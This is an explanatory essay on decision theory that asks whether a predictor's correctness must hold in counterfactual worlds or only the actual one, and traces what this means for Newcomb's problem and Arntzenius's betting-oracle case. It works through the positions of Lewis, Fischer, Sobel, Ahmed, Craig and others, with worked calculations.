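# Whether an oracle's prediction must hold across counterfactual worlds or only in the actual world

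## What does it take for a prediction to be correct, and in which worlds?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Philosophers often test their decision theories on stories that contain a predictor, which can be a person, a machine, a god or anything else that forecasts what an agent will choose or how the choice will turn out. An oracle is a predictor that tells the agent its forecast before the agent chooses. Philosophers usually stipulate that the predictor is extremely reliable, or that it never errs, but they often don't specify whether it never errs only in the actual world or also in counterfactual worlds.

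Suppose a forecaster writes down on Monday that Anna will take the train on Tuesday, and she does. The forecast was correct, but we cannot tell from this whether it would also have been correct if she had driven. The forecaster might know her habits so well that he would have foreseen the drive and written "car", or he might have written "train" anyway and been wrong.

Philosophers use possible worlds to handle questions of this kind. A world is a way things might be, complete in every respect that matters to the problem. The actual world is the way things in fact turn out, including the agent's choice. An epistemically possible world is one that the agent's evidence does not rule out as the actual one. A counterfactual world is one that would have resulted if the agent had chosen differently. The agent's credences, or degrees of belief, in the epistemically possible worlds add up to 1. Kment's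 *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* adopts a definition on which she is certain of a claim when it holds at every epistemically possible world.

Online discussions use these terms more loosely. Leong argues in the forum post *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* that an oracle's prediction has to hold only in the actual world, and reserves "counterfactuals" for worlds that do not occur. Vladimir Nesov replies in the comments that forum users usually apply the word to every world an agent considers while deliberating, including the actual one.

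### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known story about a predictor, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast her choice. If the predictor forecast that she would take only the opaque box, it contains $1,000,000; if the predictor forecast that she would take both, it is empty. The agent knows all this, and she knows that the predictor is reliable and that her choice has no effect on the earlier forecast. The predictor announces nothing, so she is not an oracle in the sense above, though Kment calls her one.

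Two possible forecasts and two possible choices make four worlds. The payoffs below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. In each label, the first word gives the state of the opaque box and the second gives what the agent takes.

| World | Forecast | Agent takes | Agent receives | Forecast correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full/One | one box | one box | $1,000,000 | yes |
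| Full/Both | one box | both boxes | $1,001,000 | no |
| Empty/One | both boxes | one box | $0 | no |
| Empty/Both | both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 | yes |

Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational, and the two main theories in the dispute weigh these four worlds differently.

### Two ways of supposing an act

Both theories score an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes. The weight of each outcome is its probability on the supposition that the agent performs the act. The disagreement is over what it means to suppose an act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had chosen. Its formula is

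EV(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) · V(O)

A is an act, O is an outcome (a group of worlds that the agent values equally), and V(O) is that value, here in dollars. Σ means the sum of the products over all outcomes. Cr(O | A) is the agent's credence in O conditional on A, which is her credence in O and A together divided by her credence in A. Kment's agent is 99% confident that the forecast is correct, whichever act she considers. Taking one box therefore scores 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000, and taking both scores 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

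Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act whose effects you expect to be best. Robert Stalnaker proposed one version in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, worked it out. They start from the thought that a person weighing a major decision asks, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. The formula is

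U(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ O) · V(O)

The new symbol, □→, marks a counterfactual conditional. "A □→ O" means that if the agent were to do A, then O would result, and Cr(A □→ O) is her credence in that whole statement. She cannot calculate it from her conditional credences alone, because she also needs a view about what would have been different had she acted differently.

That view is harder to make precise than it looks. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, borrows an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, it seems Jack would not help, because he is too angry. But Jim is too proud to ask for help so soon after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack, who is usually generous, would help.

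The second answer relies on a backtracking counterfactual, in which the past would have been different if the present had been different. Lewis thinks the conditional is vague and that each answer is right in some contexts. But people ordinarily return to the first reading, in which yesterday is unchanged and Jim somehow overcomes his pride.

Newcomb's problem allows the same two readings. Suppose the actual world is Full/One, and ask what would have happened had the agent taken both boxes. Without backtracking, the forecast and the money stay the same, so the answer is Full/Both. With backtracking, the predictor would have foreseen the different choice, so the answer is Empty/Both. Causal decision theorists commonly read the conditional without backtracking, since the agent's act does not cause the forecast. On that reading, her credence that the opaque box would be full is the same, p,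 whichever act she supposes. Her expected payoff is p × $1,000,000 for taking one box and p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for taking both, so taking both comes out $1,000 ahead however reliable the predictor is.

### Four scopes of correctness

The actual world is still Full/One, in which the predictor forecast one box and the agent takes one box. "The predictor is always right" could then mean at least four things.

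Correctness could mean that the predictor is inerrant, which *Newcomb's Problem* (Fischer, 2001) explains as being "actually always correct". Such a predictor has to be right only in the actual world, so one who tossed a coin before every forecast and happened never to miss would count.

It is stronger, in one respect, to claim that the predictor is certainly correct, meaning correct in every epistemically possible world, so that the agent gives no credence to error. Whether this is true depends on the agent's evidence as well as on the predictor. Kment's 99% predictor is not certainly correct for the agent in the story, even if the predictor never actually makes a mistake.

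Or the predictor might be counterfactually correct, meaning that it would still have forecast correctly had the agent chosen otherwise. Some theologians think of divine foreknowledge this way. Craig, in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987), sides with those who hold that God's knowledge depends counterfactually on the events God foreknows. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a closely related property, "modal" reliability, which a predictor has if its forecast is correct in the vast majority of nearby possible worlds where the agent faces the choice.

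Whether a predictor is counterfactually correct can depend on how we interpret the counterfactual. Dorst imagines a predictor in a deterministic world who calculates the choice from the laws of nature and the relevant earlier facts. If counterfactuals backtrack, a different choice would have had different causes, and the predictor would have taken them into account. On Lewis's account, as Kment summarises it, the nearest world with a different choice matches the actual one until shortly before the choice, then departs from it through a small violation of the actual laws. Because the predictor finished calculating the day before, it makes the same prediction in that world as in the actual one, and the prediction is wrong.

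Last, the predictor could be infallible, in Fischer's sense of necessarily correct: there is no possible world in which it errs.

An infallible predictor is also inerrant and counterfactually correct, because the actual world and the worlds that would have resulted from other choices are all possible worlds. It is also certainly correct if the agent knows that it is infallible; an agent who doubts this may give some credence to an error that could not occur. Certain correctness entails inerrancy if the agent's evidence is true, because the actual world is then among the worlds her evidence leaves open. Counterfactual correctness also entails inerrancy, because the word "still" in its definition implies that the prediction is correct in the actual world.

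None of these entailments holds in reverse. The lucky coin-tosser is inerrant, but nobody has to be certain of that, and the coin would have landed the same way if the agent had chosen differently. Another predictor might be right in all the nearby worlds, whatever the agent chooses in them, but wrong in some remote world where an illness has ruined its judgement. Such a predictor is counterfactually correct but not infallible, and an agent who doesn't know about its talent will not be certain that it is right.

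Authors use the word "infallible" for different items on this list. Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, uses it for a predictor that is "certainly actually correct", which is certain correctness. Noonan notes in *Two-boxing is irrational* that Gibbard and Harper use it for a predictor that in fact always predicts correctly, which Fischer calls inerrant. Noonan points out that, on Gibbard and Harper's reading, one of two statements must be false: "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have predicted it" or "if I were to take both, the predictor would have predicted it". The false one is about the act the agent does not perform. A predictor can be infallible in Gibbard and Harper's sense or in Ahmed's when one of these statements is false, but both must be true if it is infallible in Fischer's sense. The word is best kept for Fischer's sense.

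### Worlds that certainty removes and supposition restores

If counterfactuals do not backtrack, an agent can be certain that a forecast is correct even though it would have been wrong had she chosen differently. Suppose that, across the four worlds, she is certain the forecast is right and 60% confident that she will take one box. Her certainty rules out Full/Both and Empty/One, where the forecast is mistaken, so she has a credence of 0.6 in Full/One and 0.4 in Empty/Both.

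Now she supposes that she takes both boxes. If she follows EDT, she conditions on the act by discarding the worlds in which she takes one box and scaling up her credence in the rest. All her credence then goes to Empty/Both. Conditioning cannot give credence to a world that had none before, so the worlds with mistaken forecasts still have none.

CDT uses a different operation, which Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, sets out by means of an "imaging function". Instead of discarding worlds, the agent takes the credence she has in each world and moves it to the world that would result from the act there:

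Crₐ(v) = Σ Cr(w) · Tₐ(w, v)

Here w and v are worlds, and the sum runs over every world w. Tₐ(w, v) is the probability, at w, that v would result if the agent did A, and Crₐ(v) is the weight of v on the supposition that she does A. In Newcomb's problem without backtracking, taking both boxes at Full/One would certainly result in Full/Both, so the 0.6 on Full/One moves to Full/Both. The 0.4 on Empty/Both stays there. Full/Both now has more than half the weight, even though the agent is certain that it is not actual. Taking both boxes scores 0.6 × 1,001,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 601,000. When she supposes that she takes one box, the 0.4 moves from Empty/Both to Empty/One, the other world where the forecast is mistaken, and the score is 600,000.

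Gallow has a simpler case without the extra $1,000. The agent may take one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty, with identical contents. If the forecast was Lefty, each box holds $100; if it was Righty, each holds $10. The agent is certain that the forecast is accurate, which again rules out two of the four worlds. Conditioning gives Lefty a score of 100 and Righty 10. Under non-backtracking supposition, each box scores 100 times her credence that she will take Lefty plus 10 times her credence that she will take Righty. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, each box scores 64.

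An agent can consistently give weight to a world she is certain is not actual, because her certainty concerns which world she is in, while the supposition concerns what would have happened had she acted differently there. Dorst doubts that an agent can separate the two so sharply. If she thinks that the predictor errs in a substantial share of the nearby worlds where she faces this choice, then for all she knows she is in one of those worlds, and she ought to be less confident that the forecast is right. Dorst admits that this rests on little more than intuition. A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent's evidence may exclude even a very near world. Full/Both differs from Full/One only in what she takes, but her evidence about the predictor counts against her being in Full/Both.

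### A prediction's content and its truth

Holding a fact fixed means keeping it the same when imagining a different choice. "Hold the prediction fixed" is ambiguous because it could refer to the prediction's content (what the predictor forecast) or its truth (whether things turn out that way).

In Full/One, the forecast is that the agent takes one box, and it is true. If she takes both boxes instead and we keep the forecast's content, we get Full/Both, where the forecast is false. We can keep the forecast true only by changing its content, which gives Empty/Both. No row of the table preserves both content and truth, and adding detail to the story wouldn't help, because the forecast that she takes one box is false in any world where she takes two.

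Dorst uses this to raise a formal problem for Gibbard and Harper. Gibbard and Harper define a state S as causally independent of the choice between acts A and B when (A □→ S) ↔ (B □→ S), that is, when S would hold given A if and only if it would hold given B. They treat the money in the opaque box as meeting this condition. But if the predictor is counterfactually correct, the prediction would differ between the two acts, and so would the money in the box, so the condition fails.

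Dorst concludes that the definition is faulty, because a past fact can vary with a choice without being an effect of it. For example, whether he was a year away from going to the zoo one year ago depends on whether he goes today, but going today does not cause anything in the past. Gibbard and Harper's reading holds the content of the forecast fixed across choices, but not its truth.

A prediction that does not specify which act the agent performs can have the same content and still be true in worlds where the agent acts differently. In Gallow's case Sticker, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One holds a toy and the other a lump of coal, and you have a decorative sticker to put on either. An oracle announces that the gift you put the sticker on contains the toy. Suppose that your gift in fact holds the toy and that you put the sticker on it. If you had put the sticker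 on your sister's gift instead, the same announcement could still have been true, but only if the past had been different and Santa had given her the toy.

Gallow does not accept that consequence. On his account, if you had moved the sticker, the toy would have stayed where it is and the gift with the sticker would have contained coal. The oracle's actual prediction is false in that world, but the oracle would not necessarily have been mistaken there. Gallow treats the announcement as an effect of how things turn out, so the oracle might have announced coal instead.

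## Does it matter in Newcomb's problem whether the predictor could have been wrong?

Kment's predictor is right 99% of the time. Whether someone who would take both boxes from a very good predictor should take only one from a perfect predictor depends on what "perfect" means. If it means only that the agent is certain the prediction is correct, the recommendations of EDT and CDT stay the same. If it means that the predictor is infallible, Full/Both and Empty/One are no longer possible worlds, and the usual argument for taking both boxes relies on them.

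### Raising the accuracy to 1

Let r be the agent's credence that the forecast is correct, and suppose for now that r is the same whichever act she considers. EDT's scores are then

EV(one box) = 1,000,000r

EV(both boxes) = 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

The scores are equal when r = 0.5005. EDT recommends taking one box whenever r is higher, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

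In causal decision theory (CDT), the predictor's reliability, r, affects the expected payoffs only by changing p, the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Whatever p is, the expected payoff from taking both boxes is $1,000 higher than from taking one. If c is her credence that she will take one box, then p = rc + (1 − r)(1 − c). The table uses c = 0.6.

| r | EDT: one box | EDT: both | CDT: one box | CDT: both |
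|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,100 | $501,100 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $580,000 | $581,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $598,000 | $599,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $600,000 | $601,000 |

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes even to an agent who is certain that the prediction is correct and that she will take both. She expects only $1,000, but taking one box would have got her nothing. According to Craig's *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, Lewis would take both boxes even if the predictor were infallible and he knew he would get only $1,000. Gibbard and Harper also think their argument is unchanged when the predictor is perfect, but *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) quotes the passage and rejects its claim. The blog post *Against Newcomb* (2025)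 calls perfect prediction the "limit case" and reports general agreement that the predictor's exact accuracy doesn't affect which strategy is rational.

### Accuracy overall and accuracy for each act

A good track record does not guarantee that r is the same for both acts. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) quotes Robert Stalnaker's recollection of first encountering the problem. Stalnaker thought it obvious that one should take both boxes, and he was not puzzled by a predictor with 90% accuracy. He thought almost everyone would take both, so the predictor could be right about 90% of the time by always forecasting "both".

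A predictor that always leaves the opaque box empty is right about everyone who takes both boxes and wrong about everyone who takes one. Taking one box is then no evidence that the opaque box contains a million dollars, so even evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking both.

So the calculation needs two hit rates. Let r₁ be the agent's credence that the predictor forecast one box, given that she takes one, and let r₂ be her credence that it forecast both, given that she takes both. EDT scores one box at 1,000,000r₁ and both boxes at 1,000,000(1 − r₂) + 1,000. It recommends one box only if

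r₁ + r₂ > 1.001

For Stalnaker's predictor, r₁ is 0 and r₂ is 1, so their sum is just below the threshold. Fusco excludes this case by defining the predictor's "strike rate" separately for each act.

A higher overall hit rate does not solve the problem on its own. If 99.9% of people took both boxes, a predictor that always predicted two-boxing would be right 99.9% of the time. If everyone happened to take both, it would never be wrong, but anyone who had taken only one box would still have got nothing.

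Certainty does help, however. If the agent's overall credence in an error is e and her credence that she will take one box is c, then her credence in an error given that she takes one box is at most e/c. With Stalnaker's figures, e and c are both 0.1, so the limit is 1 and rules nothing out. When e is 0, the limit is 0 for any positive c. An agent who is certain that the forecast is correct, and who thinks she might take either option, must therefore set both r₁ and r₂ to 1. But if both rates were already close to 1, becoming certain hardly changes anything.

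The chance that a forecast is right is also easy to confuse with the chance that the predictor foresaw a given act. Isaac Levi accused the philosopher Terence Horgan, who defends taking one box, of inferring the second from the first. Suppose a million people play and 100,000 of them take one box. The predictor forecasts one box for 50 of those 100,000 and both boxes for everyone else. All its one-box forecasts are right, and so are 90% of its two-box forecasts. But a person who takes one box has only a 0.05% chance of getting the $1 million, worth $500 on average, while everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000.

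Horgan replied by adding the stipulation that almost everyone who took one box received the million and almost everyone who took both received $1,000. Craig argues that the original story already included this, since Nozick had supposed that all earlier one-boxers got the million. In the rest of this section, the predictor has a high success rate for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

### Fischer's asymmetry

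Lewis and Horgan disagree about what would have happened had the agent chosen differently. Lewis keeps the past as it was. Horgan thinks the counterfactuals in this problem backtrack, because preserving the predictor's accuracy matters more than preserving every detail of the past. John Martin Fischer tried to avoid the dispute in his 1994 book *The Metaphysics of Free Will*, and Fischer (2001) restates and defends his argument in a review of Jordan Howard Sobel's book *Puzzles for the Will*.

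Fischer calls a world accessible to an agent if she can make it actual. He assumes that every accessible world shares the actual past up to the choice. For example, John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, so nobody can now bring about a world in which he was not. Fischer also assumes that only accessible worlds give an agent reasons for acting.

Suppose the opaque box is full. The agent can then make either Full/One or Full/Both actual, and she gets $1,000 more in Full/Both. If the box is empty, she can make either Empty/One or Empty/Both actual, and again she does better by taking both. She doesn't know which pair is accessible, but she doesn't need to. The argument doesn't rely on any claim about what would have happened if she had chosen otherwise, so Fischer thinks that even someone who accepts Horgan's counterfactuals should take both boxes.

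But the argument for taking both boxes requires worlds that share the actual past and in which the predictor errs. There may be such worlds if the predictor is merely inerrant, but not if it is infallible. If an infallible predictor has filled the box, the only accessible world is Full/One, and if it has left the box empty, the only accessible world is Empty/Both. The agent can do only one thing, though she does not know which. Taking both boxes no longer comes out ahead on each assumption about the past, because each assumption leaves her only one option. Fischer says she should then ask in which world she would be better off. She would be better off in Full/One, so the rational choice is to take one box.

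Fischer therefore recommends taking two boxes if the predictor is inerrant and one if it is infallible. He once suggested that Nozick hinted at the same asymmetry, but later accepted Sobel's correction that Nozick never compared the two kinds of predictor.

### Carlson's objections

Erik Carlson (1998) attacked the argument for taking both boxes when the predictor is inerrant. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the counterfactuals backtrack: if the agent took only the opaque box, it would have been full, and if she took both boxes, it would have been empty. He also grants that she can do either. He then proposes that she has access to any world that would be actual if she took one of her options, since all she has to do is take that option. It follows that she has access to a world where the box is full and to one where it is empty. But Fischer says she has access to only one of these,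 because all accessible worlds share the same past.

Fischer replies with the case of a man who cannot bring himself to pick up a snake because of a traumatic event in his youth. It is true that if he chose to pick one up, the traumatic event would never have happened, but this backtracking counterfactual does not give him access to a world without the trauma. In general, Fischer says, a counterfactual about an act is made true by the closest worlds where the agent does it. She may be unable to bring those worlds about, because she can bring about only worlds that extend the actual past.

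Carlson's other objection starts from the premise that every world is accessible from itself. So if the agent took one box, a world with a full box would be accessible to her, and if she took both, a world with an empty box would be. Carlson thinks Fischer can keep his view only by saying that the agent's choice settles which worlds are accessible to her, which seems very implausible. Fischer answers that Carlson has confused what would be accessible with what is accessible. If the man picked up the snake, he would be in a world with a different past, but he cannot get to that world from the actual one.

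The snake example is not enough to support Fischer's reply. Carlson's principle is about options that the agent has, and the man does not have the option of picking up the snake. In Newcomb's problem, both sides agree that the agent can take either one box or two. The reply therefore depends on Fischer's claim that the closest worlds and the accessible worlds can differ.

Suppose the actual world is Full/One and the counterfactuals backtrack. Fischer advises the agent to take both boxes because she does better in Full/Both, which is accessible to her. But if she took both, the result would be Empty/Both, and she would get $1,000 instead of the payoff that Fischer's advice relies on. Someone not already inclined to hold the past fixed has little reason to accept the advice, so the argument is less neutral about counterfactuals than Fischer suggests.

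### Can an agent choose when only one choice is possible?

Sobel agrees with Fischer about the inerrant predictor but rejects his advice about the infallible one. Sobel had already discussed such predictors in *Infallible predictors* (1988), and in *Puzzles for the Will* he calls Fischer's view "doubly strange". He finds it strange to ask which choice is rational for someone who has no choice. If you are in a room with two doors, each with a prize behind it, and you know that exactly one is sealed shut, you can wonder which door you will leave by and hope that it leads to the better prize. But Sobel thinks you cannot deliberate about which one to leave by.

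He also argues that Fischer draws the wrong conclusion from his own principles. If only one act is possible, that act is the best one open to the agent, whichever it is. An agent who takes both boxes has done the only thing she could, so her choice is rational by default.

Fischer replies that a person can make a choice without having a choice. Perhaps you cannot deliberate about which door to leave by, but you can still consider which door to choose, weigh the reasons for each and decide which are better. He admits that this departs from common sense, which takes deliberation to require real alternatives. He answers the charge about default rationality by saying that the agent has to reason from what she knows. She does not know that one-boxing is impossible for her, but she knows that she would be much richer in a world where she one-boxes.

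This reply makes room for deliberation, but it also changes the standard of rational choice. When the predictor is merely inerrant, Fischer's agent asks what she could achieve given each possible past, but when it is infallible, she compares worlds with different pasts and prefers the one it would be better to find herself in. That is very close to EDT's rule. Someone who accepts this comparison can ask why the agent should not also make it when the predictor is merely inerrant. Fischer answers that the dominance argument takes priority in that case, which defenders of EDT deny.

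### Certainty and necessity

In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed argues that it is irrational to treat a predictor that is certainly correct differently from one that might be wrong, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. Viger and colleagues describe him as rejecting the view that one-boxing becomes rational only when prediction is perfect.

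*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* cites a 1953 article by the economist Maurice Allais. The citation suggests that the illusion is an exaggerated regard for certainty. In a common version of Allais's example, people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, because the first choice is the second with an 89% chance of $1 million added to both options.

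Switching to one box only at certainty is a mistake. Suppose an agent takes one box when r is exactly 1 and both boxes when r is anything less. At r = 0.999999 she takes both and, by her own conditional credences, can expect $1,001. At r = 1 she takes one and can expect $1,000,000, so she gives up almost the whole prize because of a one-in-a-million doubt. Neither EDT nor CDT supports the switch, since EDT recommends one box in either case and CDT recommends two boxes in either case.

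But this calculation does not refute Fischer, because his asymmetry depends on the forecast being necessarily correct. An agent who is merely certain that the forecast is correct can still move credence to Full/Both when she supposes that she takes both boxes. If the predictor is infallible, she can't, because the opaque box is empty in every possible world in which she takes both.

CDT can move the credence from Full/One to Empty/Both, so that the past changes with the supposed act. The scores are then $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, exactly as in EDT. If CDT doesn't do this, there is no other case to which it can move the credence.

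Sobel's own version of CDT has this second result, if we apply his definition as it stands. *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* explains that he uses a special conditional, which is true if the outcome is already the case and would remain so if the agent did the act, or if it is not the case but would come about as a causal consequence of the act. At Full/One, neither condition holds for any world in which she takes both boxes, because Full/Both is impossible and her act would not cause the opaque box to be empty. With credences of 0.6 in Full/One and 0.4 in Empty/Both, taking one box scores $600,000 and taking both scores only $400. These scores are not proper averages, because the weights for each act no longer add up to 1. That fits Sobel's view that the agent doesn't face a decision.

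But hardly any predictor in these stories is infallible in this sense. A machine that reads brains would malfunction in some possible world, and one that calculates from deterministic laws would err in a world where the laws were different. Lewis can therefore keep recommending two boxes for any such predictor, even if the agent is certain its forecast is correct. God is the clearest candidate for a predictor that could not err.

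### Divine foreknowledge

Many theists hold that God's foreknowledge is infallible in Fischer's sense. Craig argues that, with such a predictor, the agent should take one box even on Lewis's way of reading counterfactuals, because the closest world in which she takes both boxes must be a possible one, and in every possible world where she takes both, God has foreseen it and left the opaque box empty.

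Craig and Fischer agree on what the agent should do but disagree about whether she is free to do otherwise. Fischer holds the past fixed and concludes that only one choice is open to her. Craig says that she could choose otherwise, and that if she did, God would have believed otherwise. God's belief that she will take one box implies that she won't take both, but not that she is unable to.

J. L. Mackie and others object that the choice would then have to cause the earlier belief. Craig replies that the relation is semantic: the player's choice makes it true that she will take one box, and God knows all truths. This may explain why the belief is correct without backward causation. But the belief leads God to put money in the box, so whether the money is there still depends on a later choice. A causal decision theorist must decide whether this dependence matters as much as causal dependence.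 Nozick saw no difficulty here, writing that if the predictor sees the future, "You take only what is in the second box."

If God is merely inerrant, Craig needs the counterfactuals to backtrack, and he relies on Horgan's defence of that reading. Horgan argues that the agent is virtually certain that the predictor has not erred in the actual world, so she should ignore worlds in which it errs when deciding what to do. Ellery Eells objected that this is circular, because the agent can have the certainty Horgan needs only if the counterfactuals already backtrack. Horgan replied that her certainty doesn't depend on any belief about which act she will choose, and that he had stated it without using counterfactuals. But he later admitted that the debate was a "hopeless stalemate". Craig thinks Horgan gave up too soon, though Horgan does seem to move too quickly from what the agent believes about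 the actual world to what would have happened in another one.

Craig also draws on John Ferejohn's way of setting out the payoffs, in which the columns say whether the forecast is correct and not what it is:

| | Forecast correct | Forecast incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Ferejohn's table has one column for a correct forecast and one for an incorrect forecast. Neither choice is better in both columns, so taking both boxes no longer dominates, and the agent has to weigh the columns by their probabilities, as evidential decision theory (EDT) does. However, a causal decision theorist will object that the agent's act affects which column she is in. If the forecast was "one box", taking one box makes it correct and taking both makes it incorrect. Each column holds the truth of the forecast fixed while its content varies,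 and the two sides disagree about whether that is the right thing to hold fixed.

### Psychological coherence

Viger and colleagues argue for backtracking without appealing to God, and their argument applies to a predictor that is 99% accurate as well as to a perfect one. They agree that the agent should take both boxes if the predictor has merely been lucky. They think the interesting case is a predictor that succeeds by detecting the agent's psychological make-up, which is a common cause of the forecast and her choice. A rational person's decisions cohere with her other attitudes over time, so if she had chosen differently, she would have been different earlier, and the predictor would have noticed.

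They compare a decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it cannot affect the ball's flight. But a golfer who plans to stop her swing as soon as she has hit the ball will hit it badly, because the swing is a single movement. Similarly, they think an agent can't reliably appear to be a one-boxer and then take both boxes. They agree that a friend who replaced the agent at the last minute, and about whom the predictor had made no forecast, should take both.

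They also use the argument against Lewis's small violation of the laws just before the choice. If the violation turned a committed one-boxer into a two-boxer too late to affect the predictor, the forecast would be wrong, though the predictor is stipulated to succeed. Her choice would also be irrational, because it would not fit her psychological history.

A person's character can be evidence of what she will do, but a common cause of the prediction and the choice is not enough to justify taking one box. Nozick described a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them had a fatal hereditary disease that also makes people intellectually inclined. The son slightly prefers graduate school to baseball, but choosing graduate school would be evidence that he has the disease. Nozick thought it would be "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice cannot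 change who his father was.

Viger and colleagues would say that Newcomb's problem is different because the common cause works through the agent's reasoning. But coherence alone does not favour taking one box, since a convinced causal decision theorist who takes both acts consistently with her earlier beliefs. To call her irrational, Viger and colleagues also need the premise that a rational agent should be the sort of person who gets the million.

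### Two games in one story

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, think that the disputants are describing different games. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Let y be the agent's choice and g the predictor's guess. There are two ways to break down the joint probability of the two:

Fearful: P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y)

Realist: P(y, g) = P(y | g) · P(g)

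In Fearful's game, the predictor sets P(g | y), the probability of each guess g given each choice y, and the agent sets P(y). If the predictor makes the guess match the choice, the agent does best by taking one box. In Realist's game, the predictor sets P(g) and the agent sets P(y | g). She does not know the guess, so the probabilities of her choices cannot depend on it, and she does best by taking both boxes.

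Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the guess matches the agent's choice with probability α > ½, whichever choice she makes. The probability that the predictor guessed "both" is then α if she takes both and 1 − α if she takes one. If her choice were independent of the guess, these two probabilities would be equal. So Realist's assumption that she chooses independently of the guess can hold only if she is certain to take one particular option. Since this is true for every α above ½, Wolpert and Benford call the stipulation of perfect prediction "a red herring".

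The proof is sound, but it does not refute the usual argument for taking two boxes, because Realist treats the choice and the forecast as statistically independent, while CDT needs only causal independence. The agent in the last row of the table at the start of this section is certain that her choice matches the forecast, yet under CDT she should still take both boxes. Wolpert and Benford concede that, in conventional game theory, Fearful's game would require the agent to move first and the predictor to respond, which contradicts Newcomb's story.

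EDT and CDT would agree if the agent moved before the predictor. Suppose she has to write a computer program that will choose for her, and a person reads the program without error and fills the opaque box accordingly. Her program causes the box to be full or empty, so both theories recommend writing one that takes only the opaque box. One could treat every case of perfect prediction the same way, by saying that the agent makes her real decision before the predictor examines her and only carries it out when she reaches for the boxes.

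This is good advice only for someone the predictor has not yet examined. It leaves someone already standing in front of the boxes wondering what she is going to do, as Sobel's argument did. Many people would also have made no earlier decision for the predictor to find. Wolfgang Spohn, who places the decision at the time of the predictor's interview, admits that it sounds strange to call someone "decided all along without ever having reflected on the matter". Viger and colleagues try to remove the strangeness by treating the decision as a process that begins at the interview and ends with the choice.

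An agent might also be unsure which game she is in. Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, has her assign a probability to the order of moves and finds that she should take one box if that probability exceeds a threshold. In a simple version, let q be her probability that the contents of the box will respond to her choice, so that she gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Otherwise the contents are already fixed, and taking both gets her an extra $1,000. Her expected gain in dollars from taking one box instead of both is 999,000q − 1,000(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is above 0.001.

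The same calculation applies to an agent who accepts Fischer's advice but does not know whether her predictor is infallible or merely inerrant. If she weighs his two recommendations by the money at stake in each, she should take one box whenever she thinks there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the predictor could not have been wrong.

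## What should you bet after an oracle says you will win or lose?

The predictor in Newcomb's problem keeps its forecast secret. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, describes a case in which the agent hears the forecast before she chooses. Mary has to bet on a baseball game between the New York Yankees and the Boston Red Sox, and she is convinced that the Yankees win 90% of these games. The bets pay, in dollars:

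| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +1 | −2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | +2 |

With no oracle, the Yankees bet is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, and the Red Sox bet is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7. EDT and CDT both recommend the Yankees, because Mary's bet neither affects the game nor gives her any evidence about it.

Now suppose Mary bets on a long series of games, and before each bet an oracle tells her whether she will win it. The oracle perfectly predicts both her bets and the games, but it never names a team. "You will win" is true if she backs the Yankees and they win, and also if she backs the Red Sox and they win.

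### Why EDT backs the Red Sox

The same four payoffs look different if we sort them by whether Mary wins her bet:

| | Mary wins her bet | Mary loses her bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +1 | −2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | +2 | −1 |

The Red Sox bet is $1 better in each column. Before the oracle speaks, that is no reason to make it, because Mary is much more likely to win if she backs the Yankees. EDT accounts for this by weighting the columns 0.9 and 0.1 for the Yankees bet, which again scores 0.7, and 0.1 and 0.9 for the Red Sox bet, which again scores −0.7.

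After the oracle says "you will win", Mary is certain she will win whichever bet she makes, so EDT values a bet on the Yankees at 1 and a bet on the Red Sox at 2. After "you will lose", the values are −2 and −1. EDT therefore recommends betting on the Red Sox every time. The Yankees still win 90% of the games, so if Mary follows EDT, she hears "you will lose" nine times out of ten and loses an average of 70 cents a game. If she had ignored the oracle and always bet on the Yankees, she would have gained an average of 70 cents a game.

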